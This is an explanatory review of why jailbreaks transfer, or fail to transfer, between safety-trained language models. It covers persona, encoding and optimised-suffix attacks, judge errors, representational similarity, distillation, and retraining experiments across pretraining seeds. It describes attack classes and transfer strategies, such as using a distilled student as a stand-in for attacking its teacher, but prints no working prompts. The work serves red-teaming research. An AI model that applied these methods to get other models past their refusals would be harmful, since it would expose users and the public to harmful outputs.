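# Why safety-trained language models fail on inputs particular to each model

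## What does it mean for two models to fail on the same inputs?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that build chat assistants from such models also train them to refuse some requests, such as a request for help with a weapon or a fraud. But people have found many ways to wrap a harmful request so that a model that refuses the bare request complies. Such an input is called a jailbreak.

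Two models can refuse much the same plain requests and still fail on different disguised ones. One may comply with a harmful request framed as a story but refuse one with odd spelling, while the other does the reverse. Overall scores don't show this difference. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a retraining study discussed in a later section, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave several thousand harmful prompts to twelve small models. Each model refused between 70 and 78 per cent of the plainly worded prompts and, by an automated count, failed to refuse between 46 and 51 per cent of the disguised ones. These similar rates don't show whether the same disguised prompts broke all twelve models.

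### How a model comes to refuse

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the standard design, described in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), each layer updates a token's vector using that token and all the tokens before it, and the last token's final vector gives a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because the pick is usually random, the same prompt can produce a refusal on the first try and an answer on the second.

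A token's activation at a given layer is the vector that represents the token at that layer. Activations near the end of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt, so researchers often look there for signs of refusal. One such sign is the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones.

In pretraining, the network starts from random values and learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. One complete round of this training is called a pretraining run. It produces a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions or to refuse. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers supply example conversations and the model learns to reproduce the assistant's side of them. Next comes preference optimisation,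 in which developers supply two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the other.

A model can learn to refuse in either the supervised step or the preference step. In the post-training that Chang and colleagues used, the safety data, which teach a model what to refuse, are in the supervised step. None of the sources for the preference step is labeled as safety data, but 14,534 of its 378,301 pairs repeat a safety prompt from the supervised step word for word. All these examples also use the same chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Angell and colleagues point out that safety training is closely linked to this template.

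Jailbreaks come in many forms, and three classes cover most of what follows:

- Personas and stories leave the request in ordinary language but set it inside a role or a fiction.
- Encodings change the form of the request, for instance by putting it into a language with little training text or altering its typography.
- Optimised suffixes are strings, usually meaningless to a reader, that an automated search finds and appends to the request. The search typically scores its candidates on one particular model, so a suffix can fit that model far more tightly than a story written by a person would.

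Many personas and stories are attack templates, meaning fixed text that can be placed around any request. One set of 1,212 prompts in the retraining study combines 91 templates with 300 harmful requests.

### How often, and on which prompts

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single answer is weak evidence about a prompt. Chang and colleagues drew 20 answers from each model to every prompt. A model's vulnerability on a prompt is the share of those answers that are not refusals, and its vulnerability profile is the list of its vulnerabilities over a set of prompts. The profile's average is how often the model fails, and its shape shows which prompts the model fails on.

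An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Take one harmful request in five wrappings, and three models:

| Wrapping | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Story | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Rare language | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Altered spelling | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Optimised suffix | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **0.50** | **0.50** | **0.25** |

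A benchmark that reported only the bottom row would rate A and B as equally safe and C as twice as safe. But a tester who knew which prompts A fails on would be wrong about B on nearly every prompt, and would know exactly which prompts to try on C.

The usual measure of this similarity is the Pearson correlation. For each prompt, we subtract each model's average vulnerability from its vulnerability on that prompt, which separates the pattern of failures from their overall rate, and multiply the two differences. We then add up the products over all prompts and divide by a term for how widely each profile spreads, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. For A and B, the products sum to −0.68 and the spread term is 0.68, so the correlation is −1. For A and C, both figures are 0.34, so the correlation is 1, although C fails half as often.

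Two image recognition systems can be right equally often but wrong about different pictures. To measure this, *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) first calculates how much they would overlap by chance. If two systems are right with probabilities p and q and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the items. For example, two models with 90 per cent accuracy would both be right on 81 per cent of items by chance (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025), and both wrong on another 1 per cent. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates a chance overlap of 90.5 per cent at 95 per cent accuracy, so raw agreement between accurate systems mostly reflects their accuracy. After correcting for chance, Geirhos and colleagues found that image networks agreed with one another about which pictures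 were hard more than people did. The corrected agreement between networks and people was close to zero on two of three tests.

A correlation of 0.8 between two vulnerability profiles is less impressive than it sounds, because some prompts succeed or fail against nearly every model. These prompts raise the correlation between any two profiles, so the baseline for comparison should be above zero. Of the 3,212 disguised prompts in the retraining study, 151 broke each of the twelve models at least nine times in ten, and another 215 broke none of them more than one time in ten.

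### What sampling noise does to the comparison

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of how often a model complies with a prompt. If the true chance is one half, the measured vulnerability will typically be off by about 0.11, and the same model tested twice could easily score 0.40 and then 0.60. These errors are unrelated between tests, so they lower the correlation, and even two tests of the same model would correlate at less than 1.

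The psychologist Charles Spearman published a remedy in 1904:

corrected correlation = raw correlation ÷ √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two profiles. A profile's reliability is the expected correlation between it and a second profile of the same model, measured with the same number of answers. Chang and colleagues estimated this without a second test by splitting each model's 20 answers into two halves and correlating the halves. That correlation, h, underestimates the full profile's reliability because ten answers are noisier than twenty. A standard formula, 2h ÷ (1 + h), corrects for this. For example, a half-to-half correlation of 0.90 becomes a reliability of about 0.95.

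For one group of 32 model pairs, built on different pretraining runs, the published correlation averaged 0.778 before correcting for noise and 0.822 after. This implies a reliability of about 0.946 (0.778 ÷ 0.822), which is consistent with the 0.935 to 0.953 that Chang and colleagues report for their first twelve models. Noise therefore explains only 0.044 of the 0.222 gap between the raw correlation and 1. Collecting more answers per prompt would not remove the rest of the disagreement.

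Repeated training runs provide a good check on the correction. The team repeated the post-training of twelve models with the same base models, examples and ordering, changing only how the computation was divided among processors. The raw correlation between each model and its repeat averaged 0.945, which on its own might look like a small real difference, but the corrected correlation averaged 0.9999.

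The correction leaves two problems. If nearly all prompts break a model, its vulnerabilities cluster near the maximum, and a narrow range lowers a correlation even without noise. This affects comparisons across model sizes. The smallest models in the study, with 150 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), failed to refuse 78 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for models with a billion, and their vulnerabilities had only a third of the variance. Spearman's formula also assumes that the errors in the two profiles are independent, and errors in labelling the answers may not be.

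### Who decides that an answer is a failure

The main part of the retraining study covers 150 models and more than nine million answers to disguised prompts. That is too many for people to read, so another model, the judge, labels them. The criteria vary between studies. Chang and colleagues counted any answer that was not a refusal. Angell and colleagues had their judge score how helpful and harmful each answer was, then took both the average and the highest score over ten answers. The choice between the average and the highest score matters a great deal for borderline prompts. If a prompt draws a harmful answer one time in ten, its average score is low, but there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten answers is harmful.

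Judges also make mistakes, sometimes large ones. When two of the retraining study's authors labelled a sample of 383 answers by hand, they counted about 30 per cent as failures to refuse, while the judge had counted 55 per cent. The judge missed almost none of the failures they found, but they disagreed with nearly half of the failures it reported. Adjusting for this lowered the average vulnerability across all 150 models from 0.528 to 0.278. Other judges miss many successful attacks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a purpose-built classifier, which caught 97 per cent of successful attacks with some false alarms, with three general chat models, which caught between 6 and 65 per cent. Those judges would give very different success rates for the same answers.

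An error that scales all of a model's vulnerabilities by the same factor does not change the correlation, but an error that depends on the prompt or on the model can. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels and found that one judge correctly classified 45 per cent of one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58 per cent of another's, on a sample where guessing would score 50. The human labellers saw only answers that a different judge had flagged as harmful, which leaves out the easy refusals, so these figures describe accuracy on hard cases and not over a whole experiment. Still, a judge that is less accurate on one model's style than on another's can create or hide a difference between their profiles. Adding a second judge does not reliably correct such errors, since Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their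 judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

If two models give similar answers to a prompt and the judge mislabels both, the error makes the models look more alike. The retraining study has some evidence of this. Two people labelled 1,200 answers from four models, and in all six pairings the judge's labels gave a higher correlation (0.53 to 0.81) than the human labels (0.42 to 0.65). Judge errors may not explain the whole difference, because the two people often disagreed, and inconsistent labels lower a correlation.

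### Transfer rates and correlations

Much of the literature instead measures the transfer rate, which is how often a jailbreak that works on one model (the source) also works on another (the target). The transfer rate counts only prompts that succeeded on the source, whereas a profile correlation uses every prompt in a fixed set, including those that both models refused.

A short derivation connects them. Suppose each prompt either breaks a model or does not, the source fails on a share s of the prompts and the target on a share t, and the correlation between their failures is c. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share on which both fail. They were studying pairs of models that accept the same false claim, but the algebra holds for any two yes-or-no failures:

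both fail = s × t + c × √(s(1 − s) × t(1 − t))

Dividing by s gives the transfer rate:

transfer rate = t + c × √(t(1 − t) × (1 − s) ÷ s)

The first term is the target's overall failure rate. A target that fails on 80 per cent of all prompts has a transfer rate of 80 per cent even from a source whose failures are uncorrelated with its own (c = 0). Two well-defended models that each fail on 10 per cent of prompts, with a correlation of 0.5, have a transfer rate of only 55 per cent. A high transfer rate may therefore reflect only a weak target, and it means little without the target's overall failure rate.

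Transfer also depends on direction, unlike correlation. Suppose model A fails on 10 of 100 prompts, and model B fails on those 10 and 30 others. Every jailbreak for A works on B, but only a quarter of the jailbreaks for B work on A, while the correlation between their failures is 0.41 whichever model is taken first.

The way prompts are chosen can also make two models' failures look less alike than they are. A search run against the source keeps the prompts that worked on it, including some that worked by chance and would not work again even on an identical copy. A strict threshold has the same effect. Suppose a prompt counts as reliable only if it breaks a model in at least 18 of 20 answers. A prompt whose true success rate is exactly 90 per cent will pass that test about two times in three, so an identical copy would appear to resist it about one time in three.

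Chang and colleagues report both measures for same-run pairs, which are two models post-trained separately from one base model. The corrected correlation between their profiles averages 0.984. But a prompt that breaks one model at least nine times in ten breaks the other that often in only 75 per cent of cases. Nearly all the remaining prompts still worked on the second model some of the time. Among 240,825 comparisons of one prompt across such a pair, only one found a prompt that broke the first model at least nine times in ten and the second at most once in ten.

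## How often does a jailbreak found on one model work on another?

Published results differ on how often a jailbreak found on one model works on another. In 2023, one team found a suffix that worked on several companies' assistants. A year later, another team found that such suffixes often fail to transfer even between two models from the same developer. The results differ partly because the teams chose different attacks and models, and partly because they counted successes differently.

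### Optimised suffixes

Zou, Wang and colleagues made the early claim of broad transfer in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They ran an automated search on two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model, for one suffix that would work on both and with many different harmful requests. The resulting suffix also drew objectionable answers from models the search had not used, including the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Bard (Google's assistant at the time) and open models such as Llama 2 Chat, Pythia and Falcon.

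The suffix worked much more often on the GPT models than on the rest. Zou and colleagues suggested that this may be because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, the study's highest transfer rates are weaker evidence about transfer between models with no such link.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tried the suffixes on 13 open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Six of these, from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families, had been trained for safety with preference optimisation. The other seven (two sizes each of Guanaco and Vicuna, plus Koala, MPT and OpenChat) had not. For each suffix, the team measured how much it increased the share of 25 harmful requests that a model answered harmfully, counting any decrease as zero. Measuring the increase matters because some of these models often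 comply without a suffix.

They began with the three combinations of source models that had worked best in the 2023 study, all built from Vicuna and Guanaco. Some of the suffixes worked on MPT and the smaller Guanaco, but they failed on OpenChat. The average gain was zero on the larger Gemma, the smaller Llama 2 and one of the two Starling models.

Meade and colleagues also ran the search on the six preference-optimised models, individually and in pairs, because Vicuna might be a poor source for attacks on better-defended models. They again saw no consistent transfer. No suffix found on another family worked on either Llama 2 model, and suffixes found on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter one, and vice versa.

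These later runs are weaker evidence about transfer than they look, because the search often failed even on the source model, the one used to optimise the suffix. The three suffixes optimised on the larger Llama 2 raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of 4 percentage points, or one request in 25. Two of the three drew no harmful answers, so the third must account for the whole gain, with three requests out of 25. These runs show that Llama 2 is hard to break, but the suffixes worked too rarely on it to test whether other models share its weaknesses. The Vicuna runs are a better test because the search succeeded on the source model.

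Meade and colleagues claim that the search does not reliably find suffixes that transfer consistently, where "reliably" means in most runs and "consistently" means to a majority of the other models. A suffix that broke a third of the other models would still count as inconsistent. Many of their searches on preference-optimised models had not converged within the time allowed, and they don't rule out that transferable suffixes exist.

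### Refusing plain requests and resisting suffixes

The same study tested whether supervised fine-tuning alone can produce a model that resists suffixes. The team trained three models from the Llama 2 7B base model and compared them with existing ones. The last column of the table gives the share of harmful answers to plain requests, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | How it learned to refuse | Harmful answers |
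|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Preference optimisation | 0.0% |
| Starling 7B (beta) | Preference optimisation | 1.0% |
| Distilled Llama 2 | Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.2% |
| Saferpaca | Fine-tuning with 2,000 safety examples | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign | Fine-tuning on examples that a base model wrote from human guidelines | 4.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers | 12.0% |
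| Koala 7B | Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers | 20.4% |

The distilled Llama 2 looks safer than Starling on plain requests, but not under attack. The search broke the distilled model, Saferpaca, SelfAlign and Vicuna within its first few steps. It took much longer to break Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling, and it succeeded less often against them.

Suffixes from other models also worked better on the fine-tuned group. Meade and colleagues tested 63 suffixes from 21 models or combinations of models. Even suffixes from the best outside source produced almost no harmful answers from Llama 2 7B Chat or Starling, but transfer to Koala and Saferpaca was high. A gain of 20 points counts as high here because most suffixes gained about 50 points or less on the model they came from.

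The three home-made models and Llama 2 7B Chat all start from the same base model, so the base model can't explain this gap. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference optimisation, because Meta's post-training of Llama 2 Chat also used a different amount and kind of safety data. But it does show that training on a robust model's answers can pass on its refusals of plain requests without passing on its resistance to suffixes.

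### Thirty-three kinds of attack

Suffixes are an unusual class of jailbreak, and Angell and colleagues tested a much wider range. They took 33 attack types from an existing benchmark, including personas, appeals to authority, ciphers and odd formatting instructions. Only two of the types append an optimised suffix. They applied each type to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers per prompt from each of 20 open models, about two million answers in total. The models came from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters.

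Twenty models give 380 combinations of a source and a target. For each, the team measured how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted whether it would break the target. Strength was the prompt's average score over ten answers, and a prompt broke the target if at least one of its ten answers there scored 0.5 or more. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that broke the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. The team then averaged the two directions for each pair of models, which leaves 190 distinct pairs.

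This measure is not a transfer rate, so it can't be compared with the percentages from the suffix studies. Its advantage is that a weak target does not automatically raise it. However, prompts that fail on every model, such as a cipher too obscure for any of the 20 to answer usefully, do raise it, as they would a profile correlation.

Angell and colleagues then compared these values with a measure of how similarly two models represent text. They gave both models the same 10,000 ordinary instructions, none of them harmful, and recorded the activation of each prompt's last token at a layer four fifths of the way through the network. For each model, they listed every prompt's neighbours, the 100 other prompts with the nearest activations. A request for a soup recipe might be near other recipes in one model, while in another it might be near other short requests. The similarity score is the number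 of neighbour links that appear in both models, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

Suppose two models share 44 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt. Each model then has 56 that the other lacks, making 156 different neighbours in total, and the score is 44 ÷ 156, or 0.28. Two unrelated arrangements would share about one neighbour in 100, for a score of 0.005. Scores above 0.5 were rare in the study. The method uses only the lists of neighbours, so it can compare models whose activations have different lengths, and rotating or rescaling all of a model's activations doesn't change the score.

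No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer. Dissimilar pairs varied a lot, and some transferred well. High similarity therefore seems sufficient but not necessary for transfer in this sample. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with model size. That is possible, but only six of the 20 models are that large. They form 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

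The similarity score may also reflect shared training history. Pairs from one family are more similar than pairs from different families, and Angell noted that models in one family may share training data or have learned from one another's answers. This history could make two models both represent text alike and fail alike, without the first causing the second. The choice of layer may also slightly overstate the result, since the team chose the four-fifths point because it predicted transfer best.

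### How both results can hold

The two studies seem to conflict most over models from the same family. In one, suffixes did not transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2, while in the other, similar models, which mostly come from the same family, never showed weak transfer. Much of the conflict disappears when we account for the class of attack.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), the later version of the Angell study, reports that personas transfer far more often than ciphers. Its explanation is that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models. This is plausible, but differences in the models' skill could also produce some of the pattern. Angell gave the example of a prompt without its vowels, which a model may misread and answer harmlessly. The judge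 gives that answer a low score although the model never refused. A cipher can therefore fail to transfer because the target can't read it, and such a failure is little evidence of how the target learned to refuse.

Individual templates can also differ from their class average. Angell described one widely known persona template that works extremely well on between three and six of the 20 models and is weak on the others. It had the largest gap in effectiveness between models of any attack in the set. A single persona template can therefore be as model-specific as a suffix, even if personas are less so on average.

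Optimised suffixes are prone to overfitting, which prewritten prompts mostly avoid. Some of what a search finds will depend on accidental features of the source model's parameters that other models don't share. For a different purpose, Meade and colleagues took suffixes optimised on four of the fine-tuned models and tried them on new requests. The suffixes did better on 25 unseen requests from the same benchmark than on the 25 used in the search, and they also worked on requests about hate speech and other topics that the search had never covered. They were less effective on a more varied benchmark, but still had some effect. These suffixes had therefore not overfitted to their requests, so any narrowness in them came from fitting the model.

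Suffixes optimised on two preference-optimised models at once transferred no better than those optimised on one, even though joint optimisation should favour suffixes that don't depend on a quirk of either model. Two of the three suffixes optimised jointly on both sizes of Llama 2 drew no harmful answers from either.

An attack overfitted to one model can still work on others. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) treat suffix transfer as well established and identify three statistical properties associated with it. By contrast, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes attacks made directly on a model's internal activations, which worked on the models they were built on but failed on others.

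In the larger study, the stronger a prompt was on its source model, the more likely it was to work on another. A prompt that barely gets the source model to comply may fail on a slightly different target, whereas one that works on nearly every attempt can lose some effectiveness and still succeed. Many suffixes from the preference-optimised models were weak even on those models, so given the larger study's finding, we would expect them to transfer poorly.

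The teams also counted successes differently. The original suffix study counted any answer that contained none of a list of typical refusal phrases, even if the answer contained nothing harmful. Meade and colleagues used a classifier that labels harmful content. Angell and colleagues required the answer to be both harmful and helpful, and they warn that weaker judges considerably inflate estimates of transfer. When Meade's team used the phrase list instead, they got results close to the originals, including transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The disagreement therefore comes from the later team's stricter test and its addition of better-defended targets, rather than from a failed replication.

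The studies also differ in how many answers they counted per request, which has the opposite effect. Meade and colleagues recorded one answer, generated by choosing the most likely token at every step. Angell and colleagues sampled ten answers at random and counted the highest-scoring one, which makes borderline prompts much more likely to succeed. Such prompts were common, with nearly one in five drawing both an answer with the lowest possible score and one with the highest.

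Preference optimisation did not protect models equally against every class of jailbreak. The Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 chat models all went through it, yet the persona template that Angell described was very effective on the Gemma 2 models and one of the Qwen models. Meade's team found resistance to one kind of suffix search, the only kind of attack they tested.

### Making two models more alike

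A correlation among existing models can't separate the effect of similar representations from the effect of shared history. So Angell and colleagues changed the similarity themselves. They used distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce answers from another (the teacher). The teacher answered about 52,000 ordinary instructions and no harmful ones. Because this kind of training tends to weaken refusal, the team added refusals that the student itself had produced beforehand. They did this with three pairs from different developers:

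- Llama 3.1 8B as teacher and Qwen 2.5 7B as student
- Qwen 2.5 7B as teacher and Llama 3.2 3B as student
- Gemma 2 27B as teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as student

Similarity rose in all three pairs, mostly early in training. In the Gemma and Qwen pair it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from roughly 44 shared neighbours in 100 to 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation within one family barely changed similarity, perhaps because those models were already about as alike as their sizes allow.

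Transfer from student to teacher also increased. Prompts that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher for all three pairs, as did new suffixes that the team optimised on the student. The improvement was marginal for the smallest models and larger for the bigger ones.

This is good evidence that a model's harmless answers carry information about its weaknesses, since a student trained only on those answers became a better stand-in for its teacher, even for finding attacks. The result makes the suggestion about Vicuna and ChatGPT more credible. It also counts against the view that jailbreaks exploit only gaps in each model's safety examples, because the student was never trained on its teacher's responses to harmful requests.

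But the distillation experiment does not show that the closer match in representations caused the extra transfer. Distillation also changes other things about the student, including its wording and what it refuses. During training, transfer did not rise closely in step with similarity, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at a single layer. The 2025 version of their paper compares each student with the same model before distillation. Comparing the student with another copy of that model, trained on a third model's answers, would be more informative. If transfer from that copy to the original teacher rose just as much, the teacher's own answers would not be the reason for the increase.

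Transfer could also have increased because the students became harder to break. Suppose, in the formula from the previous section, that the teacher fails on 30 per cent of prompts and the correlation between the two models' failures is 0.4. If the student fails on half of the prompts, the transfer rate is 48 per cent. If the student's failure rate drops to 30 per cent and the correlation stays the same, the transfer rate rises to 58 per cent. It rises without the models becoming more alike, because the prompts that still break the student are a more select group.

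Something like this happened in at least one case. Before distillation, Qwen 2.5 7B scored almost 0.9 on the persona template that worked well on a few models. After learning from Llama 3.1 8B, which refuses that template, it started to refuse it too. Angell presented this as an example of safety passing from teacher to student without direct safety training, but was cautious about generalising from a single template. Up to 313 prompts that used to break the student but not the teacher therefore dropped out of the count used to measure transfer. The student became more like its teacher by losing a weakness the teacher never had, and an average transfer rate doesn't distinguish this from picking up the teacher's weaknesses.

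This result contrasts with that of the distilled Llama 2 in the suffix study, which was trained to copy a robust model's answers but stayed easy to break. The two results don't contradict each other, because the attacks and teachers were different, but they suggest that what a student inherits depends on the kind of attack.

A listener at Angell's talk raised a more basic objection, that a Llama model would represent ordinary prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet its refusals would be completely different. Angell accepted that someone could construct such a case, but replied that ordinary prompts are a harder test, so a correlation that appears even with them is stronger evidence. This is a fair defence of the correlation, but the objection still counts against similarity as a full explanation. The suffix study may already contain a real example. Llama 2 7B Chat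 and the three models that Meade's team fine-tuned from the same base differ greatly in how well they resist suffixes. They probably represent ordinary prompts similarly, although nobody has reported their similarity scores.

### Deployed assistants

Commercial assistants are harder to test than open models. Meade and colleagues saw suffixes transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo but found little transfer to GPT-4, and they put little weight on either result. OpenAI could have patched its models against known suffixes without announcing it. Outsiders also can't see what filters check the inputs and outputs, or what standing instructions accompany each user's message, so when a suffix fails they can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped it. Several teams have proposed filters that look for unnatural text, which would stop a meaningless string more easily than a well-written story.

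In the February 2026 talk, Angell said that optimised suffixes no longer work well on most current models, and that personas are probably the most common and most successful class of attack. This was a general impression, not based on measured transfer rates. The 20 open models in the Angell study all date from 2024, so neither that study nor the earlier suffix work gives a transfer rate for the assistants people use at the end of 2026.

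Results from open models may be a poor guide to those rates, because a product's failures depend on its filters as well as its model. If a company uses the same filter for two quite different models, any attack the filter misses has a chance against both. An attack that would work on two similar models may reach only one of them if their companies use different filters.

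## Do two training runs on the same data fail on the same inputs?

Existing models usually differ in their data, design and post-training, so when an input makes one model fail but not another, the result doesn't show which of these differences is responsible. Chang and colleagues removed most of these differences by comparing models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, all with the same safety training.

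The base models come from DataDecide, a public collection built for comparing pretraining data. It covers 25 data recipes and includes three pretraining runs of a billion-parameter model for each. The three runs train on 100 billion tokens each and differ only in their random seed, which determines the network's starting values and the order of the training data.

The team post-trained each of the 75 base models twice, using the same examples in a different order each time, which gave 150 models. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The prompts were the 1,212 template-request combinations described earlier and 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset of disguised requests.

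The 150 models form 11,175 pairs. The table gives the correlations between their vulnerability profiles, corrected for sampling noise.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Average correlation | Lowest and highest | Average squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-run | 75 | 0.984 | 0.966 to 0.994 | 0.97 |
| Same-data | 300 | 0.811 | 0.716 to 0.857 | 0.66 |
| Different-data | 10,800 | 0.779 | 0.456 to 0.863 | 0.61 |

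A new pretraining run on the same data lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. In all 25 recipes, the average correlation is highest for models from the same run, lower for models from different runs on the same data, and lowest for models trained on different data. Even the least similar pair from the same run is more alike than any two models from different runs. Before running the experiment, the team had predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the run.

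### How much two runs have in common

The square of the correlation between two models' vulnerability profiles is the share of the variation in one profile that a straight line could predict from the other. That share is about 97 per cent for two models from the same run, but only about two thirds for models from different runs on the same data. Failures are therefore mostly shared between runs, though a sizeable part is particular to each.

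If each profile is the sum of a pattern common to a recipe's runs and a part particular to the run, the unsquared correlation gives the common pattern's share of the variance, which is 81 per cent. One other run predicts less than that because its own particular part adds error to the prediction. Before correcting for noise, Chang and colleagues attribute about 76 per cent of the variance to the common pattern, 16 per cent to the run, 1.5 per cent to the order of the post-training examples and 6 per cent to sampling.

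Two models trained separately on the same data mostly differ in how often a prompt breaks them, and seldom in whether it can. Only about one prompt in 480 breaks one model at least nine times in ten and the other at most once in ten. The tenth of the prompts that worked best on one model broke a partner from the same training run 99 per cent as often as they broke the first model, and a partner from a separate run on the same data 93 per cent as often.

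The difference looks larger under strict thresholds. Of the prompts that break one model at least nine times in ten, 61 per cent do the same to a model from a different run on the same data, compared with 75 per cent for another model from the same run.

### How different the data were

The data had a small effect partly because the study compared similar recipes. The 25 recipes fall into five groups by source, and all draw heavily on web pages. Some differ by a single component, such as the Dolma corpus with and without its Reddit text.

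One recipe keeps only the 3 per cent of documents that a quality classifier scored highest. Its models correlate with other recipes' models at 0.647 on average, while every other recipe averages at least 0.748. For this recipe, changing the data lowers the correlation by 0.146, nearly as much as changing the run, which lowers it by 0.179.

The team also compared its models with OLMo 2 1B, a separately pretrained model that went through the same two stages of post-training. The average correlation was 0.636, which squares to 0.40. The correlation was only 0.671 even for models trained on the recipe that makes up most of OLMo 2's pretraining data. OLMo 2 differs from the team's models in more than its data, so the cause of the drop is unclear, but the result suggests that unrelated models may have less in common than the 150 models do.

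### Strong templates and easy requests

Any two models' failures overlap to some degree because some templates are strong and some requests are easily refused. To remove this overlap, Chang and colleagues used the 1,212 prompts that combine a known template with a known request. For each model, they estimated how much each template and each request raises or lowers vulnerability, then subtracted both effects.

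For example, if a model's average vulnerability is 0.5, we would expect a template that adds 0.2 and a request that subtracts 0.1 to give a combined vulnerability of 0.6. If the measured value is 0.9, the extra 0.3 comes from that particular pairing of template and request.

Before the subtraction, same-run pairs correlate at about 0.982 on these prompts and same-data pairs at 0.772. Afterwards, the correlations are 0.946 and 0.421. The gap grows from 0.210 to 0.525 because the subtraction mostly removes variation that the runs share. Of the variation that remains, a model from another run predicts only 18 per cent, while another model from the same run predicts 89 per cent.

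A tester can therefore learn from one run that a template is generally strong, but learns much less about which requests it will work unusually well with on another run. The 18 per cent applies only to these request-specific differences, while the full profiles agree much more closely between runs.

The subtraction separates the effects imperfectly. The team estimated them separately for each model, so the subtraction also removes any difference between runs in how strong a template is. Each request appears in only about four prompts, so its estimated effect will also include some of the effect of particular pairings.

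### How often models fail

The data matter more for how often a model fails. The data recipe explains 49 per cent of the variance in the models' average vulnerability, the pretraining run 32 per cent and the order of the post-training examples 19 per cent.

We can apply the same division to the disagreement about which prompts fail. Pairs trained on different data fall short of a perfect correlation by 0.221, of which 0.032 comes from the data, 0.173 from the run and 0.016 from the post-training order. The table compares these shares with those for the failure rate, including the rate according to a second judge, Qwen3Guard.

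| Source of difference | Which prompts fail | How often, main judge | How often, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 14% | 49% | 23% |
| Pretraining run | 78% | 32% | 49% |
| Post-training order | 7% | 19% | 28% |

Under the second judge, recipe and run switch order for the failure rate. The main judge's 49 per cent is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 12 to 70 per cent. These results are therefore too weak to show that the training data determine how often a model fails while the run determines which prompts it fails on. The run's large share of the pattern is better supported, because the second judge's correlations give almost the same shares in the first column.

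The failure rates don't vary much. By the main judge's count, recipes typically differ from the overall average by 3.5 percentage points, runs of one recipe by 2.7 points and post-training orders by 2.1. Comparing two recipes using one model from each therefore ranks them in the opposite order to their six-model averages 23 per cent of the time.

### Repeating a run from its own seed

All the runs compared so far had different seeds. If the seed determined which prompts break a model, repeating a run with its original seed should reproduce its pattern of failures. The team tried this twice with one base model, using exactly the same starting values and data order as the original run.

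The repeats still drifted away from the original. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the totals differ slightly. In a short test, two such runs differed by a few parts in a million after the first step and by about 2 per cent after 100 steps. By the end of full pretraining, the first repeat's parameters were 94 per cent as far from the original's as a different-seed run's were. Yet both repeats' benchmark scores and prediction error on unseen text were within the usual spread for this recipe.

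The team also pretrained two models, each with the starting values of one released run and the data order of another. The table shows how closely models agreed after post-training.

| What the two base models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same finished run | 0.985 |
| Starting values and data order | 0.844 |
| Starting values only | 0.822 |
| Data order only | 0.822 |
| Neither, including the mixed runs | 0.823 |
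| Neither, released runs only | 0.814 |

Training again with the same seed closes only 18 per cent of the gap between same-data and same-run pairs, and some of that may be due to chance. The first repeat correlated at 0.839 with the run it copied, but also at 0.828 with two released runs that had other seeds. On harmless prompts, same-seed models agreed slightly less (0.819) than same-data pairs (0.851).

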